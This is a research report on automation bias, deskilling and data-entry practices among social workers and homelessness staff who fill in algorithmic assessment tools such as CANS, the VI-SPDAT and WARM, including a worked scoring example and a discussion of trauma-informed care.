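# Automation bias and deskilling among professionals who enter data into algorithmic assessment tools

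## Assessment tools and the professionals who fill them in

An assessment tool is a fixed set of questions with coded answers, which a rule or statistical model turns into a score, a category or a recommendation. Child welfare agencies use such tools to estimate the risk to a child, homelessness services to rank people for housing, and care systems to work out how much help an older person should get. In this report, "assessor" means the professional who gathers and enters the information, such as a social worker, nurse or housing worker. The spread of these tools has raised questions about whether assessors accept scores they ought to challenge, and whether people who spend years filling in a tool keep, or ever gain, the ability to assess without it.

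### From interview to decision

The assessor interviews someone, codes their answers, and enters the codes. A calculation produces the score. Then somebody looks at the score and decides what the person will receive.

The Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS) is a clear example. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, studied its use at a private, non-profit agency that handles child welfare cases for the state of Wisconsin. Saxena observed 80 team meetings over two years and then interviewed 20 staff. CANS has 104 items in eight domains. A caseworker generally scores them on paper while talking with the child's foster parents, who supply the information about behaviour and needs. Back at the agency, the caseworker types the scores into a computer program, which calculates the mental health services the child should have, the level of foster home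 (from 1 to 5, with better-trained foster parents at the higher levels) and the rate the state pays those foster parents. The foster parents' answers therefore help set their own pay. Staff repeat the assessment every six months.

People use the word "tool" for several different things. A paper questionnaire structures an interview and leaves the conclusion to the interviewer. A rule-based scoring tool adds a formula that assigns points to answers and sets a threshold above which the person qualifies. Because the formula is written down, anyone can in principle redo the sum by hand and dispute the weights. A model trained on past cases gets its weights from records of earlier clients and what happened to them. Its output for a new client summarizes how people with similar records turned out, so anyone disputing it has to question those records as well as the weights.

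Questionnaires have often grown into the other two. Saxena and Guha trace the path in American child welfare: agencies took up structured risk questionnaires to make assessments more consistent, the questionnaires generated some three decades of data, and in the last of those decades developers began training predictive algorithms on them. (They use "algorithm" for any computation that turns inputs into an output. That covers a fixed formula as well as a trained model, so the label alone doesn't show which of the two an agency has.)

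CANS's designers meant it as a structured way for the people around a child to share what they knew and plan care, not as a predictive tool. The algorithm now uses the same answers to set services, placements and payments. A clinical therapist at the Wisconsin agency did not object to CANS as a structured way to talk about families, but did object to staff entering numbers and then basing decisions on whether they had improved. Other staff recognised CANS as an assessment but did not recognise its automated part as an algorithm, even though that part routinely frustrated them, so a survey that asks assessors whether they "use algorithms" will probably undercount those who do.

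Agencies wanted scores partly because two assessors can look at the same family and reach different conclusions, and a fixed scale is meant to narrow that gap. Money and staffing also matter. A case manager at the Wisconsin agency carries about 20 cases, and most case managers quit within two years. Agencies also compete for grants that favour "evidence-based" programmes, and they face press scrutiny both for taking children from their parents and for failing to take a child who then came to harm. A score gives managers something to cite when defending a decision. Advocates add that statistical prediction tends to be more accurate than unaided professional judgement, a claim that has been studied extensively. By 2021, according to an American Civil Liberties Union survey that Saxena and Guha cite, 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare and 11 were using it. Los Angeles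 County, Illinois and Oregon had dropped theirs by mid-2022.

High turnover makes it hard to tell whether assessment tools erode professionals' skills. If agencies buy the tools because their staff are inexperienced, then finding inexperienced staff at agencies that use them is not evidence that the tools eroded their skills.

### How much authority a score has

A score can be advice, a default or a binding result. An assessor can set advice aside without explaining why. A default takes effect unless the assessor or a supervisor overrides it, and an override often requires a written reason or a manager's signature. If the score is binding, the assessor has no authority to change the outcome, whatever they learned in the interview.

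The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives call screeners in a Pennsylvania county a risk score when someone reports possible child maltreatment, and the screeners can override it. Supporting Families' *Using algorithmic decision tools in children’s social care* (2019), a post on a British government blog, quotes the tool's developers as writing that such tools "cannot and should not replace sound clinical judgment". Saxena and Guha cite a study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues in which screeners' overrides reduced the racial bias of the tool's recommendations.

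CANS recommendations are closer to binding. Four in five of the people Saxena interviewed described a mandate to use the placement it recommended. But when the output called for a residential care centre and none had an opening, staff changed the scores and placed the child in a group home or foster home that was poorly equipped for the child's needs. Staff had to follow the output but still controlled the inputs. Rulebooks usually describe who has authority over the result, but not who controls the answers that produce it.

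The assessor's decision is often not final. In Wisconsin, the agency only recommends whether a child goes home or moves to adoption or guardianship, and a court decides. Even when a score binds the assessor, a supervisor, judge or appeal panel may be able to overrule it.

What counts as deference depends partly on whether assessors can override a score. If they can, following it is a choice, and we can evaluate whether it was a good one. Otherwise, we can't tell from their compliance whether they believed the score.

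### Discretion before there was a score

Discretion is the freedom that rules leave a professional to decide a case on its particulars. The standard account is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, a 1980 book about teachers, police officers, social workers and other public employees who deal with citizens face to face. In Lipsky's account, employers expect these workers to respond to each individual, but the workers have too little time and money to do so, and in practice they process people by routines and stereotypes. A public defender, for example, picks a few cases to push to trial and settles the rest as well as possible. A teacher takes special satisfaction in the progress of the few children who got real attention. Workers come to see these adaptations as necessary to doing the job, and will defend them. Lipsky attributed the adaptations mostly to how the work was organised, and much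 less to the workers' prejudices or education.

Before scoring tools arrived, according to Lipsky, tired professionals with too many cases used mental shortcuts rather than weighing each case freely on its merits. A scoring tool may therefore replace an unwritten routine with a written one. The unwritten routine may bend more easily for an unusual case, but Lipsky found that workers tended to hold their private conceptions of the job rigidly and closed them to discussion. A published scoring rule is at least open to argument.

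Professionals were losing discretion before predictive models were introduced. *Professionals, discretion and public sector reform in the UK* revisits Lipsky and distinguishes between discretion over rules, tasks and values. It draws on research about schoolteachers and social workers to examine how each type fared under roughly 25 years of reform, and concludes that front-line professionals had far less influence over the rules than before. Researchers who attribute lost discretion to a new tool therefore have to account for the discretion managers had already taken away.

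### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output without checking other available information. It leads to commission errors, in which someone acts on a wrong output, and omission errors, in which someone overlooks a problem because the automation did not flag it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates did a simulated flying task. Half had a monitoring aid that prompted them about events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and half had only the instruments. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed the directive an average of 3.92 times out of six, and nearly a quarter followed it every time, although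 the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always right and the aid was sometimes wrong.

Blind faith can't be the whole explanation, because the students underrated the aid, guessing that it prompted them correctly about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%. The aided group also did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the unaided group, so automation bias can occur even with a tool that improves decisions on average. Professionals won't necessarily do better than undergraduates. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, reports that poor monitoring of automation occurs in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't fix it.

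People can also make the opposite error and reject a correct output. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, treats over-reliance and under-reliance as opposite failures to match trust to what a system can do. It also repeats a finding from earlier reviews that people are more likely to trust an output unduly when it is harder to verify. This matters a great deal for assessment tools, because an assessor looking at a risk score has no equivalent of the gauge that Skitka's students could check.

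Tools that run on interview answers also differ from cockpit aids in how they get their information. Romeo and Conti divide the handling of information into four stages: acquiring it, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. In Skitka's task, the aid acquired its own information. With an interview-based tool, the assessor acquires the information, the tool analyses it, and who selects the action depends on how much authority the score has. An assessor can therefore make an omission error about something they already know. Suppose an older woman mentions that her daughter, who does all the cooking, is about to move abroad, but no item in the tool covers the coming month. If the assessor disregards the daughter's move because the score came out low, that is an omission error.

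### Two meanings of deskilling

Most current research uses "deskilling" to mean a professional's loss of an ability through lack of use. Newcomers can instead fail to acquire a skill, because the tool takes away the practice that would have built it. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call this "upskilling inhibition" and see the danger among trainees, who learn by working through progressively harder cases under supervision.

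Automation bias and deskilling have been studied less than the terms suggest. Natali and colleagues searched systematically for papers on AI and deskilling in medicine and ended up with 22, of which six were interview studies and the rest were reviews, essays and opinion pieces. Some of the papers treated over-reliance as a cause of deskilling, while others treated it as a result. Deskilling is hard to study partly because skills fade slowly and the abilities most at risk, such as tacit knowledge and interpersonal skills, are the hardest to test.

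"Deskilling" also has an older meaning. *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (Braverman, 1974) analysed the "scientific management" that the engineer Frederick Taylor promoted in American factories. Under this system, managers collect what workers know about the job and reduce it to rules. They move the planning into an office, so that the people who do the work no longer think it out, which Braverman called the separation of conception from execution. Then they use their monopoly on the knowledge to control each step. Braverman expected mental work to be treated the same way. He thought nobody had improved on a trade union editorial that described employers gathering up craft knowledge and "doling it out again only in the form of minute instructions".

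An assessment tool can fit Braverman's account of deskilling quite well. Its designers take what experienced assessors look for and turn it into a form with weighted items. But Braverman's deskilling is a property of the job. When a veteran social worker moves into a form-filling post, the job is deskilled immediately, while the social worker keeps their abilities at first and may lose them later.

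Studies of social work have tended to follow Braverman. Carey (2007), in *White-Collar Proletariat?*, applied Braverman's deskilling thesis to 23 agency care managers and found deskilling and heavier workloads, but also some processes that prevented the full effect. The findings are evidence about how management had reorganised the work, but they don't show that any of the 23 had become worse at assessing people.

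### Four claims, and what would support each

Suppose a caseworker enters a child's answers, the tool returns a low level of need, and the child's placement in a low-level foster home collapses within weeks. The caseworker may have deferred to the score despite good reason to doubt it, or may have doubted it but no longer had the authority to change it. The caseworker may have lost the skill to see that this child needed more, or never learned it. Or the tool may not have fit the caseworker's training, because it had no item for the things the caseworker was taught to look for. These explanations can look the same from the outside.

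To show excess deference, a researcher needs cases in which the score was wrong, the assessor was free to override it, and better information was available. Ideally, a comparison group also decides the same cases without a score, as in Skitka's experiment. A high rate of agreement is weak evidence of excess deference, since assessors may agree with a score because it's right. A high rate of overrides doesn't prove good judgement either. The Supporting Families post describes a hypothetical social worker who escalates a child's case despite a low-risk score because the mother sounds severely disturbed on the phone. In another example, the same social worker overrides a low score because she heard that morning about a child's death in a similar-sounding case. Only an independent check on the two families could show which override was warranted.

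Lost authority is the easiest to establish, and doing so requires no psychological evidence. The evidence is in statutes, manuals, software permissions, and records of who may override a result and how often anyone does. Researchers should also watch people work because, as CANS shows, staff who can't change a result may still be able to change the answers that produce it.

To show that professionals have lost skill, researchers have to test them without the tool. They can test the same people before and after a period of using it, or compare them with similar people who never used it. Newcomers have no earlier skill to measure, so researchers have to compare those who trained with the tool with those who trained without it. In either case, they have to separate the tool's effect from that of staff turnover. Professionals' reports that they feel deskilled are a reason to run such a test,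 but can't replace it.

A tool may not fit an assessor's training, even if the assessor shows no error or weakness. An expert with full authority and a healthy distrust of scores could still find that a tool records the past month's behaviour when they were trained, in trauma-informed care for instance, to look for causes. Researchers could look for evidence of this misfit by comparing the tool's items with what the training teaches, and by examining cases where the two point to different decisions. Staff testimony is valuable here because staff experience the conflict directly, but it can't settle whether the tool or the training is the better guide to what the child needs.

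## How an interview becomes a score, and how assessors shape the answers

An assessor decides what to enter before there is any score to follow or override. Researchers who observed this step in homelessness services and child welfare found that answers change during data entry, sometimes by accident and sometimes because staff alter them on purpose.

### The VI-SPDAT

The Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) is a short questionnaire for deciding which homeless people to help first. Since 2012, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development has required the communities it funds to assess people in a standard way. The consultancy OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions created the VI-SPDAT to meet this need by merging two of their questionnaires. Moses and Oliva (2022), in *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward*, date the first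 version to 2013 and report that it had reached at least 39 states by 2015.

Community Solutions and OrgCode's *VI-SPDAT Manual* (2014) gives the interviewer a narrow job. Interviewers should accept "yes", "no", a refusal or a one-word answer, and politely interrupt if someone starts explaining which risky things they do. They may swap in a local term such as "emergency department", but they may not reorder the questions or fill in answers from what they already know. The designers wanted a person to be able to complete the survey with anyone, including a stranger. If the interviewer doubts an answer, or the score falls near a cut-off, the manual recommends the full SPDAT, a longer assessment that also draws on observation, documents and other professionals. It warns against letting case managers settle borderline scores at their discretion.

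The first version left four judgements to the interviewer: whether the person showed signs of poor hygiene, serious illness, problematic drug or alcohol use, or severe mental illness. Version 2 dropped all four. OrgCode and Community Solutions' *Changes in the VI-SPDAT v2.0* (2015) lists this among the biggest changes, with the comment "Subjectivity of the observer is eliminated."

Version 2 for single adults, which OrgCode and Community Solutions' *Vulnerability Index* (2015) sets out in full, has 27 questions and a maximum of 17 points. It usually takes less than seven minutes, and the interviewer needs no special training. Anyone aged 60 or over gets a point. The other 16 points depend on the answers, and questions often share a point. For example, a person who answers "yes" to one of the six questions about physical health gets the same single point as a person who answers "yes" to all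 six. Someone who scores on physical health, substance use and mental health gets an extra point for having all three.

The total leads to one of three recommendations:

- 0 to 3: no housing intervention.
- 4 to 7: an assessment for rapid re-housing, which usually means moderate, time-limited help.
- 8 or more: an assessment for permanent supportive housing, which means intensive help that may never end.

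### A worked interview

Suppose an outreach worker interviews a woman named Denise using version 2. Denise is invented, but the point rules are the real ones.

| Scored item | What Denise said | Code and points | What the code leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 58 | Under 60: 0 | How her health compares with her age |
| Where she sleeps | In her car | Other: 1 | She parks under a light because she is afraid |
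| Time homeless | Ten months, for the first time | Under a year, one episode: 0 | In two months she would get the point |
| Emergency services | An ambulance took her to the emergency room and the hospital admitted her. Police once told her to move on | Four contacts: 1 | Three of the four happened on one night |
| Risk of harm | Nobody has attacked her since she became homeless. She won't answer the question about harming herself or others | No, refused: 0 | Why she refused |
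| Money | She has a part-time job, and a bank wants her to repay a card debt | Debt, income: 1 | Her husband ran up the debt |
| Daily activity | She sings in a choir | Yes: 0 | She misses it when she can't afford gas |
| Self-care | "I manage" | Yes: 0 | She has no toilet at night |
| Relationships | She left a husband who beat her | Yes: 1 | He is still looking for her |
| Physical health | She has heart disease | Yes: 1 | How serious it is |
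| Medication | She skips a pill that makes her need the toilet | Yes: 1 | She would take it if she had a bathroom |
| Abuse or trauma | She is homeless because of her husband's violence | Yes: 1 | This is the same event as the relationships point |
| Legal trouble, exploitation, substance use, mental health | "No" to every question | No: 0 | Whatever she didn't want to tell a stranger |

She gets no extra point for combined conditions, so her total is 7, and the recommendation is an assessment for rapid re-housing. One more point would have meant an assessment for permanent supportive housing.

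She would have scored 8, without being any worse off, if she had admitted to a suicide attempt instead of refusing the question. The self-care question could also have added the point, because it asks about basic needs that include using a restroom. Denise has no restroom at night, which is why she skips her pill. Interviewers may clarify a question that someone seems to have misunderstood, so two workers could both follow the rules and record different scores. One who asks "even at night?" will probably hear "no" and record an 8, while one who accepts "I manage" will record a 7.

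Suppose the worker also knows from an earlier conversation that Denise took an overdose in the spring. The worker can't enter this, because the answers have to come from Denise during the interview. A worker following the manual would refer her for a full SPDAT, which only helps if the community uses that tool.

Many of the details the codes leave out affect what Denise needs. Skipping a heart pill because there is no toilet adds the same point as selling painkillers. Her husband's violence adds two points, but the danger that he will find her adds none, because the question about attacks covers only the time since she became homeless. Communities can add their own questions, and the designers suggest safety planning as one topic, but the answers don't change the total score.

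The score also depends on the version of the tool. Version 1 gave a separate point for kidney disease but not for heart disease. Version 3, OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index* (2020), gives one point in total for being 60 or older, being pregnant, or having a physical, mental or cognitive condition that calls for help with housing. A 62-year-old who needs help because of both schizophrenia and heart failure would get one point under this rule and three in version 2. The maximum score fell from 17 to 15, but the cut-offs stayed at 4 and 8.

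### From triage to allocation

The VI-SPDAT score is officially only advisory. The version 2 form recommends only a further assessment, and OrgCode's *Workbook* (2020) states that the tool shouldn't be used to decide what type of housing a household gets. But the 2014 manual said communities could start by referring people directly to housing programmes based on their scores, though it called this less precise. In records from 16 American communities for 2015 to 2018, Petry, Hsu and colleagues (2021) found that the communities appeared to follow the scoring guidelines when matching people to housing.

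OrgCode announced in December 2020 that it would phase the tool out. According to Moses and Oliva, one of its concerns was that communities were relying on the score alone to allocate housing, which is close to what the manual had allowed. Some communities also lacked proper training. At least three studies had found unintended racial disparities in the results, and OrgCode cited racial and gender equity as a reason for putting its effort elsewhere. According to the Canadian Alliance to End Homelessness page *Triage and Assessment Tools*, support would stop at the end of 2022, and nobody had yet released a full replacement.

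More than one in four of the roughly 400 American bodies that plan homelessness services kept using the VI-SPDAT, according to the USC Center for AI in Society's *CESTTRR Final Report* (2023). San Diego was still using it in January 2025, as the last step of a longer triage process. The Regional Task Force on Homelessness' *VI-SPDAT Messaging* (2025) requires outreach workers there to build rapport before they start the questions.

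There is a reasonable argument for keeping some standard form. Moses and Oliva point out that caseworkers used to have complete discretion, so a person's chance of housing could depend largely on which caseworker they got. Standard questions reduce that problem, but Denise's case shows they don't remove it.

### How CANS came to set payments

CANS, the child welfare assessment used in Wisconsin, has moved further from its original purpose than the VI-SPDAT has. Its designers drew on communication theory and expected people to discuss a child first, then record their conclusions as scores. In Wisconsin, the scores come first, and an algorithm uses them to determine the child's services, the level of foster home and the foster parents' pay.

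These three results are linked, since a higher level of need leads to a higher-level home, and the two together determine the payment. Policymakers expected the formula to allocate money fairly and to save money over time, because good care would reduce children's needs and the cost of meeting them. But good foster homes are scarce, and Saxena and Guha found that the payment became the result people cared about most. Foster parents and caseworkers both knew that the payment depended on the mental health items, so it began to influence how they scored them.

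Caseworkers complete CANS every six months, and also within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home. The score reflects the child's behaviour over the past 30 days, so the payment is in effect open to renegotiation at least twice a year, based on a single month.

The evidence about how staff responded comes from Saxena and Guha's ethnography. Saxena observed 80 meetings, listening to staff discuss real children for more than 90 hours. Of these meetings, 25 were 90-minute planning meetings held in the first 45 days of a case. The other 55 were hour-long reviews, which the agency holds at about five, ten and fifteen months and then until the case closes. Saxena then used the interviews to ask about frustrations raised in the meetings, so the findings don't rest only on what staff chose to bring up with a researcher.

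The 20 interviewees were eight supervisors, six permanency consultants (who handle the legal work of finding a child a permanent home), two case managers, two data specialists, a programme director and a clinical therapist. Saxena and Guha chose experienced people because case managers turn over quickly. As a result, they interviewed only two case managers, the front-line staff who deal directly with foster parents. They interviewed no foster parents, birth parents or children.

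The study covers one agency in one state, and child welfare rules vary a lot between states. It provides good evidence that staff edited answers and explained why. It doesn't report how many assessments they edited or how large the edits were, and nobody rescored the children independently.

### Why staff edit the answers

The most sympathetic reason for raising a score is to keep a child in their current foster home. Children who move repeatedly between foster homes tend to do worse, partly because they can't form lasting relationships with the adults who look after them. A higher score brings the foster family more money, which can help when the family is struggling and the agency has nowhere else to send the child. Caseworkers at the agency saw this as the only way to keep supporting some placements.

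Staff also thought the basic payment was too low. Exaggerating a child's mental health needs was a convenient way to raise it. The six-monthly reassessment makes the temptation stronger, because when foster parents help a child to settle, an honest score falls and their pay falls with it. One supervisor described foster parents who took children to activities and gave them a normal social life, but received half the rate of others who put in no effort.

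Sometimes the pressure comes from foster parents. Staff said most did their best, but that some took in several children and ran foster care as a business. A supervisor explained that if the last child had brought in $1,500, these foster parents treated that as their standard rate and demanded it for the next child. Case managers then came under pressure to score the new child high enough to bring in the same amount.

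Staff also change answers for reasons other than pay. As with the full residential care centres, they do so when the algorithm recommends a type of home that has no openings. Saxena and Guha describe the same problem with a recommendation for a level 4 foster home. Staff also raise scores ahead of a crisis they expect, because CANS has no way to record it. One consultant described a child who becomes severely depressed every year around the holidays, so that one of the foster parents has to quit their job to provide full-time care.

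American homelessness staff have similarly reassessed clients to justify matching them to a particular service. They sometimes did this when they had already judged a client to be more vulnerable than the score suggested, according to interviews by Karusala and colleagues cited in *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025).

### Gaming or repair work

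Saxena and Guha call this editing gamification because new caseworkers learn from experienced ones how to get a higher payment without raising red flags. But they prefer the term "repair work", meaning the extra labour staff do to fix problems the tool has caused. On this view, the algorithm disrupts decisions, and staff have to put them right with little time, few resources and pressure from their organisation. Staff aim to make the tool serve families as well as the people who control the budget.

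The agency's programme director rejected the word "gaming". She argued that government policy is contradictory and that people like her exist to interpret it. In her view, CANS is "basically policy", so staff bend it as they bend other policies. Saxena and Guha relate this to the difference between a rule, which applies automatically when its conditions hold, and a professional standard, which leaves room for interpretation. Caseworkers treat CANS as a standard, although the state runs it as a rule.

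That defence works better for some edits than for others. Raising the score of the child who gets depressed every December makes the record a better guide to what the child will need, but it's hard to see what a caseworker repairs by raising a score to match the last child's $1,500, which makes the record less accurate. The edit that saves a placement is harder to classify, because it helps the child while misdescribing them. Good intentions aren't enough to justify an edit either, because exaggerating to get one family extra money leaves the agency with less to spend on a child whose caseworker reported the truth.

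A formal override would avoid some of this. The caseworker could leave the true answers in place, record a different decision, and explain that no suitable home was available. Managers would then know how often the recommendations were impossible to follow. When caseworkers edit the answers instead, the records show neither the problem nor the work staff did to get around it.

### What happens to the record

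Saxena and Guha found that exaggerated scores were sending some children to services they didn't necessarily need, such as individual therapy. An underfunded system pays for those sessions. The agency's data specialists showed the researchers several cases in which payments had kept rising because people were gaming the algorithm, although policymakers had expected payments to fall as children improved.

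The scores also no longer describe the children reliably, because staff raise some to increase a payment and change others to fit a vacancy, and they record neither the change nor the reason. An analyst might be able to correct the data if every score were known to be 10% too high, but these changes are neither uniform nor documented. Later studies of mental health in foster care, and predictive models trained on the data, will therefore partly reflect payment rates and the supply of foster homes.

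Such editing also affects how researchers can study automation bias. Suppose an algorithm recommends a group home and the child goes to one. The records would look as if staff had followed the recommendation, even if they had chosen the group home first and edited the answers until the algorithm recommended it. A very high rate of agreement between scores and decisions could therefore come from staff who hardly trust the scores. The Wisconsin edits are evidence that the staff who made them did not defer blindly to the algorithm, but they also show that these staff lacked the authority to disagree with it openly.

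Caseworkers do all the work of collecting this information, work that Saxena and Guha call "data labor", but have little control over what happens to it. They resented having to supply answers to a system that then took decisions away from them. The agency enters its case data in the state's central system but can't download it to examine its own practice. It trains and certifies all its caseworkers to complete CANS, but doesn't train them to handle the conflicts that arise when CANS is used to set placements and pay.

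### Judgement in unedited answers

Assessors have to make judgements even if they never edit anything. Caseworkers using the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), a child welfare tool that more than 30 states adopted, rate how well parents cooperate with the agency and how stressed the caretaker is. The parents have no input into either rating.

Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, used a statistical model of about 2,000 cases from Washington State to find which WARM items best predicted the tool's rating of overall risk to the child. Each one-step increase in the risk rating for cooperation went with about 52% higher odds of a worse overall rating. For caretaker stress, the figure was about 41%.

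Caseworkers who rated parents as uncooperative also tended to rate the child as being at greater risk. The overall rating also comes from the caseworker, so these figures don't show that the children of uncooperative parents suffered more harm later. The cooperation rating correlated at 0.5 or more with other subjective ratings of the parents' care. This could happen if a caseworker forms one general impression of a family and applies it to every item.

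Cooperation also depends on the caseworker. A parent may cooperate with someone who listens and refuse to speak to someone who doesn't, but the form records the result as a fact about the parent. One reason to keep the item is that a parent who won't let anyone see a child might be hiding abuse. However, the Washington data don't show whether a parent refused for that reason or because the caseworker treated them badly.

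Saxena and colleagues also compared the WARM scores with the same caseworkers' notes. The WARM score was "no risk" in 31.5% of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, and in 27% of cases where they described economic hardship. Conversely, when the notes indicated no risk from the child's inability to protect themselves, WARM still showed at least moderate risk in 45% of cases.

These percentages are not error rates, because nobody knows whether the score or the note was right. Both could be right if, for example, a caseworker scored a case as high risk because sexual abuse had occurred, then wrote that there was no continuing danger because the child's main caregiver had acted to protect them. Or the caseworker may have written the notes later and remembered things differently. An algorithm that uses only the scores leaves out any explanation in the notes. Some tools provide free-text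 fields for such context, as in Australian aged care, but the text can affect a score only if a person or program reads it.

The assessor's job also affects which needs are identified. Saxena and Guha cite a 2004 study by Lyons and colleagues, who found that clinical therapists were more likely than caseworkers to detect mental health needs with CANS. Therapists have medical training in spotting these needs and are paid to provide the services that follow. For a caseworker, each need means more work finding a provider and making appointments. The comparison can't separate skill from incentive, so it doesn't establish that the therapists' scores are the correct ones.

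The caseworkers in that study tended to understate need relative to therapists, while caseworkers in Wisconsin often exaggerated it. The difference makes sense if caseworkers score with the consequences in mind. They have a reason to score low when a high score only creates more appointments, and to score high when doing so keeps a foster family from giving up.

### Recording what people say in Toronto

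One possible response to this is to have assessors write down exactly what people tell them. Toronto trains its homelessness staff to do that, and Moon and colleagues studied the results. Over three months, they made 19 visits to eight service providers, including the city's central call centre, a street outreach group and several shelters. They interviewed 31 staff and observed 21 for a total of about 60 hours. The observations matter because workers may not notice or mention the small decisions they make while filling in a form.

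Toronto developed its own tool with front-line staff, service users, Indigenous organisations and anti-racism committees. It doesn't use the VI-SPDAT because the people it consulted thought such tools could be biased. The city's intake form collects basic information that helps staff find a suitable bed or service. Shelter workers also classify each person as having low, medium or high needs, but the classification is meant to guide support and doesn't rank people for housing.

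Even without a score to manipulate, the answers were often inconsistent. Privacy rules prevent shelters and outreach teams from seeing each other's records, so a person has to answer many of the same questions at each one. The call centre can see more of a person's history, but its staff still have to repeat the main questions if the person calls again after 24 hours. Beds are so scarce that people usually have to call again. Some become angry and stop giving serious answers. One worker asked an upset white man which race best described him, and he said he was Black. Workers have to enter such answers as given, so the database can show one person with several races or genders.

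The same practice can hide medical needs. A person arrived at a shelter straight from hospital, weak and struggling with the stairs, but told the intake worker that they had no medical issues. The worker deliberately recorded that answer to respect the person's wishes and let them get to bed, expecting a housing worker to ask again after building some trust. But anyone who saw only the form would think the person was healthy.

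The setting also affected the answers. Only two of the six shelters the researchers visited held intake interviews in semi-private rooms. Others held them in open areas near the entrance or in a dining hall, where noise made it hard to hear and people were reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. At one shelter, the worker sat in an office and interviewed the person in the lobby by phone. Two shelters used paper forms, which staff later typed into the computer while residents interrupted to ask for medication or a turn at the laundry. Some forms were out of date and lacked questions the computer required.

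Moon and colleagues watched six shelter intakes, each done by a different worker in a different way. When workers realised they had missed a question, some went back and asked it, while others recorded that the person had not provided an answer. In one case, a worker's shift ended partway through, and a colleague finished the intake from the first worker's notes. The sample was small and came from one city, and the researchers didn't measure how often the final records were wrong. But the observations show that an empty field can mean either that the person refused to answer or that nobody asked.

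Front-line staff generally didn't think about how analysts might later use the data. Some wondered why anyone would study data collection when everybody followed a standard process. Other cities are using records like these to train AI models that predict homelessness. A developer who finds three different answers from the same person has to decide which one to treat as true, probably without knowing that the person gave two of them in anger.

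Toronto's main safeguard is that staff can keep changing the form. A shelter worker gave the example of someone who refuses to name a next of kin on the first night but offers a friend's name a few months later, which the worker can then add to the intake. These updates correct early answers without anyone having to invent them, but they take time and trust. Some Toronto shelters have enough staff to get to know their residents. At others, shelter workers have little time for this and leave the assessment to a housing worker.

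## Why scoring tools conflict with trauma-informed care

The Wisconsin caseworkers who fill in CANS are also trained in trauma-informed care, which assumes people may have lived through trauma, looks for causes behind behaviour, and avoids causing further distress. Most of the staff Saxena and Guha interviewed thought the tool got in the way of that training. They object that the score counts recent behaviour, while they are trained to ask what lies behind it. Homelessness staff complain about the VI-SPDAT too, but mostly because the interview questions can upset people and discourage honest answers. A gentler interview could solve that problem, but not the conflict between CANS and the caseworkers' training.

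### The six principles

The standard guidance on trauma-informed care comes from the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a US federal agency. Policy Research Associates' *Trauma Basics* (2024) reproduces SAMHSA's definition of trauma, which has three parts: an event or set of circumstances, the person's experience of it as harmful or threatening, and lasting adverse effects on how the person functions. The same event can traumatize one person and not another, so a list of events can't show who needs help with trauma.

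SAMHSA (2014) built its approach on four assumptions. Everyone in an organisation should realise how common trauma is, recognise its signs, respond by changing how the organisation works, and avoid traumatising people again. Six principles follow, which SAMHSA's *Implementing a Trauma Informed Approach* summarises roughly like this:

- Safety, both in the physical setting and in how people treat each other.
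- Trustworthiness and transparency in how the organisation makes decisions.
- Peer support from people who have lived through trauma themselves.
- Collaboration and mutuality, which includes levelling differences of power between staff and the people they serve.
- Empowerment, voice and choice, building on people's strengths and experience.
- Attention to cultural, historical and gender issues, beyond stereotypes and biases.

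*Six Principles of Trauma-Informed Practice*, an adaptation by the anti-trafficking organisation CAST, stresses that its principles are a guide and not a prescribed set of procedures. An organisation can therefore easily claim to follow them, and the claim is hard to test. A scoring interview is a prescribed procedure, so some conflict with the principles is likely whatever the questions are.

*Screening and Assessment*, a chapter of SAMHSA's manual for behavioural health services, recommends screening for trauma so that staff can spot symptoms early and step in before they get worse. Clinics can usually offer treatment to the people they screen, but a homelessness service may have only a place in a queue to offer the people it scores.

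### The principles in a scoring interview

A person assessed with the VI-SPDAT may have to answer questions about self-harm, exploitation and abuse within minutes of meeting the interviewer, in an order the interviewer can't change. CAST's version of the safety principle gives high priority to safety as the people being served define it. The fixed order makes this hard, because the interviewer can't postpone the question about violence until the person seems ready.

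In the opening script of OrgCode's VI-SPDAT for young people, interviewers ask for permission, warn that some questions are personal, and say that nobody will be upset if the person declines to answer. Multnomah County's *Guide to Conducting the Coordinated Access Tools* (2025) tells assessors in and around Portland, Oregon, to say plainly that the process doesn't guarantee housing. It's harder for interviewers to be open about the scoring. Minnesota Housing published comments from a survey of 286 people, including 123 assessors, involved in the state's system for assessing homeless people and referring them to housing. One respondent pointed out that telling people the highest scorers get referred would encourage them to answer for points. Another found it difficult to explain how such personal questions led to housing.

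People being assessed can skip a question, but Multnomah County's assessors must warn them that doing so may affect their score. Denise, the invented woman who scored 7 on the VI-SPDAT, stayed below the cut-off for permanent supportive housing partly because she refused the question about harming herself. Someone who finds a question unbearable therefore has to decide whether to answer it anyway or risk missing out on housing to protect their privacy.

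The tool's scoring also conflicts with the principle of building on strengths. Denise's choir added nothing to her score, and she might have gained a point by giving it up. One Minnesota respondent complained that the questions dwell on everything working against a person in their life. Multnomah County asks assessors to acknowledge each participant as the expert on their own life, but that expertise doesn't affect how the tool weights their answers.

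Cultural differences create a practical problem for scoring. Some communities treat mental illness as taboo or understand it in religious terms, so a question that one person finds routine may be very hard for another to answer. Peer support needn't conflict with scoring, because an agency can hire people who have been homeless to do the interviews.

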